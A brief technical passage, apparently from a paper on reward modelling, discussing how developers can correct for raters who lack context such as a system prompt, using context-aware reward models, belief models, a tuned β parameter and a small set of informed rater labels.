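When the missing fact is a system prompt, a context-aware reward model is the most natural choice, because the developer already has the text. Belief models are better for facts that the developer can establish for the dataset's outputs but cannot easily show to raters, such as confidential details about a user. Adjusting β makes sense when the developer has few informed judgments but a fair number of raters noticed the clue.

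A small set of labels from raters who saw the system prompt would help with each correction. The developer could use these labels to train a reward model to judge within that context, or to measure how often a judge wrongly flags a correct choice. The developer could also test a belief model by checking whether its calculated values predict what the informed raters prefer. Setting some of the labels aside would provide cleaner test data than uninformed raters can supply.
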